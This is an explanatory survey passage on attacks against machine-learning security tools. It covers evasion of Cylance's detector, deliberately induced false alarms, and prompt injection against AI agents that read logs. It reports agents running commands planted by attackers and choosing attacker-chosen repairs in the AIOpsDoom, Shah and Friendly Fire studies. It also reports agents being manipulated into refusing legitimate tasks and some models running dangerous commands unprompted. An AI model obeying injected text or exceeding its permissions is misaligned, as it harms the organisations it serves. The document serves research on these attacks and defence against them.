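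Skylight Cyber published its findings on 18 July 2019. Three days later BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, replied that this was "not a universal bypass as reported", because it affected only one of the product's anti-malware components and only in certain circumstances. The company had added tampering checks to the code that extracts features, adjusted the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

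The reply was right that the method failed on some files. The claim about a single component is less reassuring, because Skylight Cyber had run several of its modified tools on computers protected by Cylance and no other component stopped them.

The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, assessed the attack in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). It reported that the attack succeeded 50% of the time in Cylance's own tests, compared with the roughly 85% it attributed to the researchers, and considered the attack easy at either rate. It expected the fix to stop the text that Skylight Cyber had used, but thought the remaining features would "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". The center inferred this from attacks on image recognition and knew of no public evidence on whether it also held for program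 files.

BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported in September that SE Labs, a testing company BlackBerry had hired, had tried the original technique and others on the updated business product, which detected every modified file. A day later, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it had not been able to check the business edition. Both reports may well be true, since they cover different editions. However, BlackBerry did not say how many files SE Labs had tried, and a product that detects the variations in one test may still miss others.

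The Cylance bypass only made the product miss malware. The risk was greater for companies that had replaced their older scanner with Cylance and relied on the model alone. Skylight Cyber recommended combining machine learning with older techniques, and the CERT Coordination Center told developers to keep using signatures and rules.

A lasting fix may require retraining the model. Musser and colleagues point out that retraining can be expensive, so some developers may keep using a model with a known weakness.

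### Defences that weaken other defences

One response to an attack like this is to train the detector on manipulated examples as well. This method, called adversarial training, usually makes a model harder to fool, but it can also make the model reveal more about its training data.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, measured this with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether an example was in a model's training data. They compared ordinary image classifiers with classifiers trained using six methods of resisting manipulation. Half the pictures in each test came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

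On a standard set of small colour photographs, the attacker was right 57% of the time against the ordinary model and 76% against one with adversarial training. The attacker's improvement over guessing was about 3.5 times as large against the model with adversarial training. On a set of face photographs, one of the other methods increased this improvement 4.5 times.

Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answer when someone slightly alters a picture, but this works much better on the pictures the model trained on. The model in the photograph test classified 96% of altered training pictures correctly, but only 47% of altered new ones. An attacker can therefore guess whether a picture was in the training data by altering it and checking whether the model still recognises it with confidence. Adversarial training also lowered the model's accuracy on new, unaltered photographs from 95%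 to 87%.

These figures come from images and may not carry over to malware or spam. The privacy risk also depends on the training data. Revealing that a well-known virus was in the training set does little harm, but a filter trained on customers' emails might let someone confirm that a company had received a particular message.

In *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) surveyed how defences for machine learning affect one another and found many similar conflicts. The table lists a few that are relevant to security tools. Differential privacy, in the third row, adds random noise during training so that no single example has much influence on the model.

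| Defence | Meant to reduce | Can make easier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | Evasion | Membership inference, copying the model |
| Removing unusual training examples | Poisoning | Membership inference for the examples that remain |
| Differential privacy | Membership inference | Evasion |
| Explaining each decision | Hidden bias | Evasion, poisoning, copying the model, membership inference |

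The first and third rows show how hard it can be to combine defences. A developer who uses differential privacy to fix the leak from adversarial training may make the model easier to fool again. However, at least one study in the survey found that differential privacy with the right settings could improve resistance to manipulation.

Another drawback of removing unusual examples is that some of them help a model to be accurate, as Duddu and colleagues note. This could matter a lot for a malware detector, because the first few samples of a new kind of attack are likely to look unusual.

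Their survey covers 56 combinations of a defence and a risk. They found no earlier research on 14 of these, and tested two of the 14. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still listed such trade-offs among the main challenges, so a vendor that adds a defence should also repeat its tests for the other attacks.

Giving up explanations is probably the hardest of these defences for a security team, because analysts need to know why a detector raised an alert before they can judge it. But most of the risk comes from explanations that outsiders can read, so an organisation can show its analysts the reasons for an alert and leave those reasons out of any message returned to the sender.

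## False alarms caused on purpose

An attacker can also make harmless things look harmful, so that the defence or its staff do the damage. The poisoned SpamBayes filter that blocked a competitor's bid was one example. Many attacks of this kind work without changing the training data, because the attacker only needs to know what sets off the detector.

Attackers can use false alarms to set off an automatic response, such as deleting a file, which does damage immediately. They can also target the analysts who read alerts. When an analyst has to act first, a false alarm mainly takes up their attention, and the worst damage comes if they miss a real attack in the meantime.

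### Teaching a filter to block normal traffic

Worms like Witty spread faster than people can write detection rules, so researchers built systems that write the rules automatically. These systems collect suspicious network traffic, look for recurring strings of bytes, and block any later traffic that contains them.

Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed that an outsider could choose what Autograph, one of these systems, blocked. Autograph treated computers as suspicious if they appeared to be scanning the network for victims. The researchers made two computers behave this way and then send fragments of ordinary requests for a web page. Autograph turned the fragments into rules that would have blocked real visitors to the page.

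The researchers tried this with three pages on their university's website. When the fragments were long enough for Autograph to use, at least eight out of ten attempts succeeded at every setting. Many of the resulting rules would have blocked all requests from Internet Explorer, then the most popular browser. But they gave Autograph only the traffic from their own two computers, so the attack might need more machines on a busy network.

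One defence is to compare each new rule with past traffic and discard it if it matches anything normal. Chung and Mok argued that attackers could get around this by targeting pages that do not exist yet. News sites often put the date in a page's address, so an attacker could create a rule that blocks next week's stories. The rule would pass the check because it matches nothing in the past traffic.

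### Deleting a database by making it look infected

Antivirus products often delete or quarantine files without asking anyone. In *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish*, Bar and Cohen (2023) looked for ways to make these products delete the wrong files. Both work for SafeBreach, which sells software for testing defences. They found a harmless 15-character string that made Microsoft Defender treat a file as malicious.

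Websites store text from strangers in their databases, for example when someone registers for an account. If this text contains the string, Defender may delete the whole database. The string would do nothing without the antivirus software. The attack worked on five common database systems on Windows, and on Linux computers running a Kaspersky product.

In their demonstrations, the researchers got all the access they needed through a public web form. Techzine's *Vulnerability in Windows Defender leads to data loss* makes the attack sound harder than that by reporting that attackers must first have access to the files or databases.

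Microsoft issued a fix in April 2023 that protected most databases but not, for example, the logs of several web servers. A second fix, in December, made Defender ignore database records with a particular layout, according to *EDR = Erase Data Remotely* (Bar and Cohen, 2024). Bar and Cohen then deleted a database whose records had a slightly different layout. They also found that Defender now ignored malware disguised as one of the exempt records, so the fix for false alarms had given attackers a way to avoid detection. After both fixes, they could still delete databases from four of the five systems.

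Microsoft replied that it had made several improvements and that customers could turn off automatic actions. It said its approach "strikes a good balance between mitigating the risks and providing the functionality" that users expect. Kaspersky planned improvements but did not consider the problem a security vulnerability. That position makes some sense if a vulnerability means a mistake in the code, since the product was deleting files that matched a pattern, as its designers intended, but a company could still lose its customer records.

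Products from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, which relied on machine learning rather than byte patterns, did not react to the string. Keeping signatures alongside learned models, as was advised after the Cylance bypass, therefore has the drawback of leaving a product open to this kind of false alarm. But the researchers had designed their string to match a byte pattern, and attackers can cause false alarms in learned detectors in other ways, such as by corrupting the labels they learn from.

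### An accusation of sabotage

Two former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that the company had tricked software from Microsoft, AVG, Avast and others into flagging harmless files (Menn, 2015, *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*). They said that some of these products had deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. According to Dark Reading's summary of the Reuters report, the alleged campaign peaked between 2009 and 2013.

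The alleged method exploited the trust between antivirus companies. According to bit-tech's *Eugene Kaspersky denies sabotaging rivals' software* (2015), the former employees said Kaspersky had sent deliberately mislabelled files to a service that vendors use to share malware. Part of the alleged motive, according to iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, was to punish smaller companies that copied Kaspersky's work instead of developing their own technology.

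The company denied running any such campaign, and its founder, Eugene Kaspersky, said it had been a victim of similar attacks. Two anonymous sources are not enough to settle the matter. But Krebs on Security (2015), a security news site, found support for a milder version of the claim. The chief executive of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, said both companies had experimented with ways to expose vendors who blindly accepted their rivals' verdicts. A company could use much the same files to test for copying or to sabotage rivals, so the dispute is largely about intent and what happened to customers.

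### Making language models refuse harmless requests

Many language model services use a safety filter that detects and blocks harmful requests. Some models are also trained to refuse them. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) tested whether an attacker could make both kinds of safeguard reject ordinary requests.

In the researchers' main experiment, the attacker could add a short piece of text to the template that a user's software wraps around every request. To create this text, they started with a plainly harmful request and used a program to shorten and scramble it. The program kept changes that made the text shorter or less obviously harmful, as long as the filter still reacted. They then added the result to harmless requests, such as general questions, programming tasks and maths problems.

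Adding about 30 characters of text made Llama Guard 3, a filter whose internal weights are public, reject over 97% of these requests. Attacks that didn't use the weights still achieved rejection rates of up to 87%. They worked much less well on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which refused at most about 16%.

Two existing defences both reduced the attack's success in tests, but they left the filter detecting fewer than 30% of harmful requests and rejecting more than 10% of harmless ones even when nobody was attacking it.

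The experiment's least realistic assumption is that an attacker can edit the templates on someone's computer. An attacker with that access can probably do worse things, although the researchers argue that odd refusals would be harder to notice than a crash.

Later attacks need less access because they exploit systems that look up documents before answering. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) planted documents containing instructions to answer a dangerous question instead of the user's. The model then refused to answer, which blocked about 79% of the targeted questions in one collection when the system used GPT-4, and about 25% in two others.

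That method works poorly against the newer GPT-5.2. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated it on one of those two other collections in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, it blocked only 5.6% of questions, and none when a filter removed documents containing suspicious instructions. Their own attack plants a document that contains no instructions but makes the subject look dangerous or legally restricted, such as an invented court order protecting someone's identity. Models from different companies tend to refuse similar things, so an attacker can test the document on one model and use it against another. Across nine models, and after the same filtering, the attack's success rate was 67.3% higher in relative terms than the average for the best older attacks.

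Agents can also stop work because of a false warning. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) put invented compliance notices into documents that agents had to read during 51 office tasks. The table shows how often agents failed with the notice present, counting only tasks they could complete without it.

| Model | Normal instructions | Also told to prioritise caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
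| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |

The extra caution made all three models easier to stop, and Gemini went from the most resistant to the least. It still completed 96% of the tasks that had no false warning, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

Asking the agents to check warnings against official records, and labelling which sources they could trust, helped them complete more tasks despite the false warnings. In a set of 15 document tasks, Gemini's completion rate rose from 13% to 100%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73%. In a set of publishing tasks, GPT-5.4's rate rose only from 31% to 38%. The method also depends on records that the attacker can't change.

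An attacker may also be able to cause harm by slowing a checker down, without getting a false verdict from it. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that check each of an agent's actions before it goes ahead. They planted text that resembled the checker's own list of risks to assess, which led it to write a very long analysis. Across eight models, the checkers generated 13 to 63 times as much text as usual, and in one system the delay grew by a factor of up to 148.

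Limiting the length of the analysis does not fully solve this, because an attacker can still make the checker reach the limit. If the system then allows the action, the attacker can get a harmful action past the check. If it blocks the action, the attacker can stop legitimate work.

### Flooding the people who read alerts

Around 2001, several people independently wrote tools that could overwhelm analysts with false alerts. In *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) tested theirs on Snort, a free program that compares network traffic with a public list of attack patterns. Their tool could imitate almost every pattern on the list. They knew of three similar tools, called Stick, Snot and Trichinosis.

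Giovanni, who wrote Stick, explained the idea in *Fun with Packets*. Organisations hire just enough people to handle a normal number of alerts, so a large number of false ones makes it impossible to find the real attack. Stick caused more than 450 alerts in two seconds, and they appeared to come from random addresses across the internet. At that rate it would produce 60,000 alerts in less than five minutes, and an analyst who spent one minute on each would need 1,000 hours to read them.

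The flood worked because Snort checked each packet of data separately. Many real attacks require two computers to set up a connection first. Stick sent packets that looked like part of an attack without this connection, and Snort raised alerts anyway. Giovanni recommended checking that a connection had been set up, as did Patton and colleagues.

Some detectors also stopped working under the load. Giovanni, posting as Cortez (2001), reported that a version of RealSecure had shut down during testing. Its maker, ISS, released a fix, but Roesch (2001), who wrote Snort, thought the fix only kept the program running without making it check connections properly. If so, analysts would still have received the flood of false alarms.

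A flood of false alerts can hide a real attack, but Patton and colleagues listed other uses for them. An attacker could fake the source of the traffic to make an innocent organisation look guilty, or cast doubt on a detector's records as evidence. A more patient attacker could deliberately produce the cry-wolf effect by repeating a harmless action until analysts learned to ignore the alert, then using the same action in a real attack.

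There is little evidence that intruders have used floods of false alarms as cover. Patton and colleagues found it hard to tell whether anyone was already exploiting the weakness, and neither they nor Giovanni documented a real intrusion hidden this way. A successful case might be hard to recognise afterwards, since the one real alert would look much like the thousands of false ones around it.

Researchers have nevertheless kept working on defences. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) proposed a way to reduce alerts during a flood while trying to keep the important ones. *RADAMS* (2021) called such floods "informational denial-of-service" attacks and treated them as a problem of managing analysts' attention. Triage agents could read a flood much faster than people, but an attacker might be able to slow them down with the kind of text Zhou and colleagues used.

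### When automatic blocking pays

Giovanni wrote that automatic responses were rare in 2001 because they could cause a self-inflicted denial of service. They are now a standard part of EDR, so a designer needs some way of deciding when they are worth the risk. Compared with doing nothing, automatic blocking pays when:

p × h × B > (1 − p) × f × D

Here p is the base rate, the share of all events that are harmful. The hit rate h is the share of harmful events that the tool blocks, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of harmless events that it blocks. B is the harm that a correct block prevents, and D is the damage from a wrong block.

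Suppose a company receives 100,000 files a year, of which 100 are malicious. Its scanner blocks 90 of the malicious files, each of which would have cost the company $20,000, so it prevents $1.8 million of harm. It also blocks 0.1% of the 99,900 harmless files, and each wrong block costs $500 in lost work. With these invented figures, the scanner saves far more than its false alarms cost, but an attacker can reverse that by deliberately causing enough of them.

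| Situation | Wrong blocks | Damage from wrong blocks | Net benefit of blocking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No induced false alarms | 100 | $50,000 | $1.75 million |
| Attacker raises the false-alarm rate to 5% | 4,995 | $2.5 million | −$0.7 million |
| Attacker causes one extra wrong block, of a database worth $2 million | 101 | $2.05 million | −$0.25 million |

Automatic blocking costs more than it saves once the false-alarm rate passes about 3.6%. If analysts would have stopped half of the attacks anyway, only half of the $1.8 million is due to the scanner, and the limit falls to 1.8%.

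A designer who tests the scanner on ordinary files will measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and conclude that blocking is clearly worthwhile. Giovanni similarly complained that designers of intrusion detectors considered false alarms only in normal traffic. Designers of a tool that acts automatically also need to test how high an attacker could push the false-alarm rate and which files the attacker could get the tool to block.

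The last row of the table is probably more worrying, because the false-alarm rate hardly changes. Limiting automatic blocks per hour would help against a flood but would not protect the database. The company could exempt the database from automatic deletion, but it would then have to make sure malware could not use the exemption, as malware could after Defender's second fix.

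## Language models that read what the attacker wrote

To get past a conventional detector, an attacker needs some knowledge of the features it measures. When the detector is a language model, the attacker can also try prompt injection, which means simply writing instructions to it.

The weakness arises because these models receive the developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the log entries as one sequence of text. The developer can label where the log entries begin and end, but the labels are text too, so an attacker can imitate them. Programmers largely solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data as commands. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate instructions from data in language models. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues,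 describes prompt injection in general as an open problem, especially when attackers adapt to the defence.

### Why security tools are exposed

A chatbot's user can attempt prompt injection by typing it into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider puts the text somewhere a model may read it later, such as a web page. The attack can only work if the victim's model opens that page.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that attackers don't need a separate step to get their text in front of a security tool's language model. When someone tries to break into a website, the server records the address they requested, the username they tried and the browser name they sent. The attacker chooses all three, so a single request can carry both the attack and a message to the model that will later review it.

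Error messages have the same weakness. When a visitor's input makes a program fail, the program usually logs the input with the error so that engineers can find the cause. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) notes that any user of an application can get text into its logs this way, without special access.

Some defences increase the exposure. A decoy is a fake resource, such as a cloud storage folder, that no employee has a reason to open, so almost any contact with it is suspicious. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a prototype decoy with an agent that works out what each visitor did. But an attacker who suspects a decoy can leave file names for the agent to read, which the cloud provider will record word for word. Manivannan and Alharthi recommend separating the provider's own data, such as the visitor's network address, from text that the visitor supplied. They consider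 this separation a precondition for real use, but their prototype does not yet do it fully.

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to use against AI agents. In an earlier case that Shah mentions, attackers planted an instruction in an extension for Amazon's coding assistant, telling the assistant to delete cloud storage and shut down servers. However, most of the evidence on how often such attacks work comes from experiments.

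### Attacks labelled harmless

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as an assistant to security analysts. The model had to label log entries as harmful or harmless, summarise them, and recommend a response. The researchers combined these three tasks with four kinds of planted message and four levels of defence, which made 48 conditions. Each condition used 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks. Every attack entry contained a planted message in a field that an attacker could control.

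Messages almost never worked if they told the model to ignore its earlier instructions or looked like encoded text. In the labelling task, both kinds failed every time, even with no defence.

The most effective message in that task was written as if by a senior member of the security team. Without a defence, the model labelled 68% of these malicious entries harmless. For summaries, the most effective message imitated the end of the log entry and added a verdict, as if the analysis were already complete. It misled the model in 96% of summaries.

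The table shows how the defences changed these two results, along with the average for all twelve combinations of message and task.

| Defence | False authority, labelling | Imitated verdict, summaries | Average of all attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Structured prompting: fields marked as untrusted data | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Structured prompting and a keyword filter | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
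| Structured prompting and a fixed list of answers | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

The defence with the best average did worse than simple marking against false authority. A fixed list of answers limits what the model can write, but the model has already read the false claim by the time it chooses. A SOC that uses a model only for labelling might therefore do better with marking alone. (The difference between 15% and 22% is small enough to be chance, but the difference between 15% and 33% probably isn't.)

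The averages also include the two kinds of message that almost never worked, which makes the defences look better than they are. An attacker who knew the most effective message for each task would succeed 33%, 38% and 20% of the time on the three tasks against the defence with the best average, or about 30% overall.

The misleading summaries were hard to recognise because most left out the attack, described it mildly or concluded that no action was necessary. Few called it harmless outright, so a program that checked for the word "harmless" would have missed nearly all of them. An analyst who read only the summary would have had little reason to look at the log.

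Pandey and Bhujang tested one small, older model on artificial logs. The model had no tools, so it could not look for other evidence or do any damage. The attacker could not revise a message after seeing how the model reacted. A newer model would probably resist these messages better, but a persistent attacker would probably write more effective ones. The researchers also included harmless entries, to catch any defence that labelled everything harmful, but they did not publish false-alarm rates for them. It is therefore hard to tell how much extra work the defences would create for an analyst.

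Another of their results shows how quickly such findings go out of date. They wrote a simple program to imitate a language model, using success rates from earlier research. The program predicted that telling an undefended model to ignore its instructions would work 92% of the time in the labelling task, but the real figure was 0%.

### Repairs chosen by the attacker

A model that can act on what it reads may misjudge an attack and then take a harmful action. Operations agents, for example, are AI agents that keep an organisation's software running, a use called AIOps (AI for IT operations). When a website starts producing errors, the agent reads the logs, looks for the cause, and proposes or carries out a repair.

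Pasquini and colleagues built a tool called AIOpsDoom that tricks these agents into choosing a harmful repair. It works without an account on the target system or knowledge of how the system works inside. The tool sends requests that cause errors, and the application logs some of the text in those requests. That text contains a plausible but false explanation for the errors and a repair to match. The flood of errors can also trigger the alert that starts the agent.

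The researchers tried this on three test applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site. They tested two agent designs, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on three harmful repairs: installing software from a source the attacker controls, going back to an old version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials.

The agent chose the attacker's repair in about 90% of trials. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. The hotel site had the lowest rate, 82%, because attackers could get text into its records only as part of a web address, which garbled the text. A separate language model judged whether each repair matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of its judgments by hand and found no mistakes.

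These figures count repairs the agent chose, and in some organisations an engineer would have to approve them before they were carried out. But the agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one demonstration, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to the explanation. This detail would have made the report look well researched to an engineer.

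The researchers also tried ten well-known ordinary prompt injections in the same setting. None worked, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in about half of the trials. The false repairs probably worked because they offered the agent an easy way to complete its task rather than asking it to abandon the task.

This may also explain why prompt injection detectors missed them. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 did not flag any of the planted text, and a research detector called DataSentinel caught 15% of it. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean text, so a company that tested them only on its normal logs would have found nothing wrong.

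### Removing the attacker's words

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes outsiders' text before the agent sees it. Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends a unique marker through every public input of the application and searches the logs for it. The tool creates a template for each kind of log entry that contained the marker. It then replaces any text that appears where the marker did with a neutral label, such as "User 12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one visitor caused a hundred errors. Engineers can still read the original logs.

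With this defence in place, every attack failed, and the agent remained about as useful as before. The researchers gave it 12 ordinary faults to detect, explain or repair, three times each. It succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the defence and 18 without it.

The defence depends on finding every place where outsiders' text can appear. A defender who knows the application's code has an advantage over an attacker but could still miss one, and some log entries may have no regular structure for a template to match. The defence also does not stop attacks that reach the agent in other ways, such as through a malicious tool that somebody installs for it.

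Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on AI-run security operations centres, which process the same kinds of records in much the same way. The defence may not work as well there. An engineer repairing a broken website can usually ignore what visitors typed, but an analyst investigating a break-in often needs to read it. If a visitor typed a database command into a login form, replacing the command with "User 12" would remove the main evidence of the attack.

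A SOC could have a conventional detector check the original text and pass only its verdict to the model. Prompt injection would not work on such a detector, but other kinds of evasion would.

### How much the choice of model matters

Shah compared eight models on a similar task in April 2026. Each model acted as an assistant that investigates problems in a company's cloud systems. Shah planted 32 commands in logs and error reports and tested each one five times, for 160 trials per model. The test software intercepted every command, so none did any damage.

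One version of the instructions allowed the model to investigate and fix problems, while another required it to report its findings and make no repairs.

| Model | Ran the planted command when allowed to fix problems | Ran it when told only to report | Ran any dangerous command when allowed to fix problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% |
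| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% |

The rate for GPT-4o is much lower than in the AIOpsDoom trials, but the two studies counted different things. Shah counted only cases where the model's first dangerous command was exactly the planted one. Pasquini and colleagues counted any proposed repair that matched the attacker's aim, and they adapted their attack text to each application.

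Instructing the models not to make repairs protected most of them almost completely, but it also removes much of the reason for buying an agent that makes repairs. An operator who relies on the instruction must trust the model to obey it, and Llama often didn't, so an agent without the tools to change anything would be safer.

Detecting an attack did not always prevent harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 72% of trials and never ran the planted command, but in 19% of trials it ran another dangerous command while investigating. It ran no dangerous commands on Shah's ten harmless comparison logs, so the planted text probably contributed to this behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro once identified a suspicious command, removed the part that would have sent data to the attacker, and ran the rest.

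Some models were dangerous even without an attacker. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, some of which described repairs engineers had already completed.

Shah also tested commercial filters for prompt injection. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts when they were not in a log. Shah reported this to Google, which replied that "safety guardrail bypasses in our AI products are not in scope" for its reward programme.

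Shah wrote the planted texts by hand and gave the agents unusually broad powers, so the rates might be lower for real products. Still, other researchers have attacked real coding agents through error reports. In June, *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) described an attack by the company Tenet Security that could make such agents run an outsider's code. Tenet planted a fake report in Sentry, a service that collects software errors, and succeeded 85% of the time, according to The Hacker News (2026).

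### A security review that ran the attacker's program

On 8 July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the effects of AI on society, published an attack called Friendly Fire. It targets coding agents that a developer has asked to look for security problems. Its creators, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, tested two products:

- Anthropic's Claude Code, with the models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8
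- OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.5

Both products can run commands on the developer's computer. The researchers used a mode in which an AI classifier approves commands it labels as safe, and the developer reviews only the others. Anthropic calls this auto mode, and OpenAI calls it auto-review. At the time, users had to turn it on.

The researchers took a free software library that looks up map coordinates, added some files of their own, and asked each agent to test the library's security. The agent read the files, decided that one of the added programs was part of the testing, and ran it without asking for approval. A real attacker's program could have done anything the agent had permission to do on that computer.

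The researchers designed the files for Sonnet 4.6, but they also worked on the other three models. In some runs, the newer Claude models noticed a problem but ran the program anyway. Sonnet 5 observed that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 found that the program did not match its supposed source code. The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the library contained any prompt injection, and neither found any.

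This attack meets the test for a vulnerability that the tool itself adds, at least in most cases. The library's own code never used the added program, so a developer who installed the library without a review would have been safe from it. A conventional scanner would have read the files without running them. A human reviewer might also have run the program, but the agent ran it without the developer choosing to. The agent was the genuine product, whereas the Trivy attackers had to replace the scanner with a malicious version.

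AI Now Institute reports that the Friendly Fire attack succeeded "numerous times" but gives no success rate. The researchers stopped once their program had run and did not try to gain further privileges, move to other computers or escape from a sandbox. The Hacker News says that nobody had reported criminals using the attack, and that it works only when an agent in one of these modes reviews code from someone else.

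In an earlier, less careful attempt, the maintainer of a free testing tool planted an instruction for AI agents to delete users' code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but some other agents did not.

### Can better models fix the problem?

The AI Now Institute argues that developers can't fix the flaw in the model, because language models cannot distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions. The attack worked unchanged on models from two companies, which supports this view. Two outside experts agreed in the press, including Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, who told Infosecurity Magazine that the problem is "not a defect that can be trained away" (*Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*).

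Training does seem to greatly affect how often attacks succeed. In Shah's tests, the success rate ranged from 86% to zero. But the zero was for Sonnet 4.6, the model Milanov and Khlaaf designed their attack for. A perfect score against a fixed collection of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will resist an attack designed for it.

The researchers told both companies about Friendly Fire, although it fell outside the companies' official programmes for reporting flaws. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* reported that neither company had answered its request for comment by publication. No public reply from either company to this particular attack has turned up since.

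In August, Anthropic published evidence on the general problem in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which announced that new sessions on most of its paid plans would use the mode that Friendly Fire had exploited. According to the announcement, as quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, Anthropic had hired Trajectory Labs to test the mode. The testers made 720 attack attempts across 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

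Sonnet 5 had also run the Friendly Fire program, which seems to conflict with Trajectory Labs' result. Trajectory Labs used the versions available on 17 July, nine days after AI Now published, and Anthropic may have changed something in between. Or perhaps none of the 72 scenarios resembled Friendly Fire.

The result is also statistically uncertain. If all 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would mean that the true success rate was probably below about 0.4%. But repeated attempts at one scenario are likely to end the same way, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%. Even that limit applies only to attacks similar to those tested.

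Later that month Johann Rehberger, whom Willison considers one of the most credible researchers in this field, published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in 60% to 80% of runs. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that each figure comes from only five runs.

These results suggest that better models and classifiers stop most known attacks, which is valuable because many criminals reuse them. But an organisation can't count on the model to resist a skilled attacker who has time to experiment, and attackers can buy the same products to practise on.

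### Should defenders use agents at all?

AI Now published Friendly Fire partly as a warning about official policy. Several programmes in 2026 have promoted AI for cyber defence:

- A White House executive order of 2 June promotes advanced AI for innovation and security.
- Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses its models to look for flaws in important software and propose fixes.
- OpenAI's Daybreak offers security tools to organisations, and its Patch the Planet initiative helps people who maintain free software.
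- Palantir has proposed a software security standard called MA-S2.

The AI Now Institute advises organisations not to use agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. Its more detailed advice covers any agent that reads untrusted data and can run code or reach sensitive systems. It also covers agents whose output informs security decisions, which would rule out most triage agents now on sale.

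Mahammadli accepts the diagnosis but rejects this conclusion. In his view, the danger comes from giving one agent untrusted data, the power to run commands and access to a sensitive environment, with only a classifier for protection. An organisation can separate these three. Vaughan (2026), in *The Friendly Fire Exploit*, similarly argues that Codex's default settings, which confine commands to a sandbox, would have blocked the attack. Willison also favours limiting what an agent can reach, even after reading Anthropic's results.

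The AI Now Institute has replies to several of these points. Sandboxes have flaws too, and researchers disclosed two in Claude Code's sandbox in the first half of 2026. An agent that can't run commands is less useful. Asking a person to approve each step defeats the purpose of automation, and people get tired of checking.

The last objection is well supported, since Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts. The argument about sandboxes is weaker. Friendly Fire did not test one, and an attacker would need a second flaw to escape one, which may not exist in the version the victim uses. A sandbox can be worth using even if it sometimes fails, and Ormandy also recommended one for virus scanners.

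AI Now also considers the benefits unproven, arguing that nobody has shown that AI helps attackers enough to justify the risks of using it in defence. That argument has become harder to maintain since ITPro reported OpenAI's claim that a new model for security work found thousands of vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The count does not show how many of the flaws were serious, and OpenAI sells the model. But if defenders can find flaws this way, attackers with a similar model probably can too, and defenders who gave up such tools would leave those flaws for others to find.

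The right answer probably depends on what the agent reads and what it can do. An agent that searches a company's own code reads relatively little text from strangers, so the company can get much of the benefit at fairly low risk. Reviewing other people's code is riskier, and some of the new programmes encourage it. A company that does this could run the agent on a separate computer that holds no passwords or keys, and erase that computer afterwards. An attack like Friendly Fire would then gain very little unless it also escaped from that computer.

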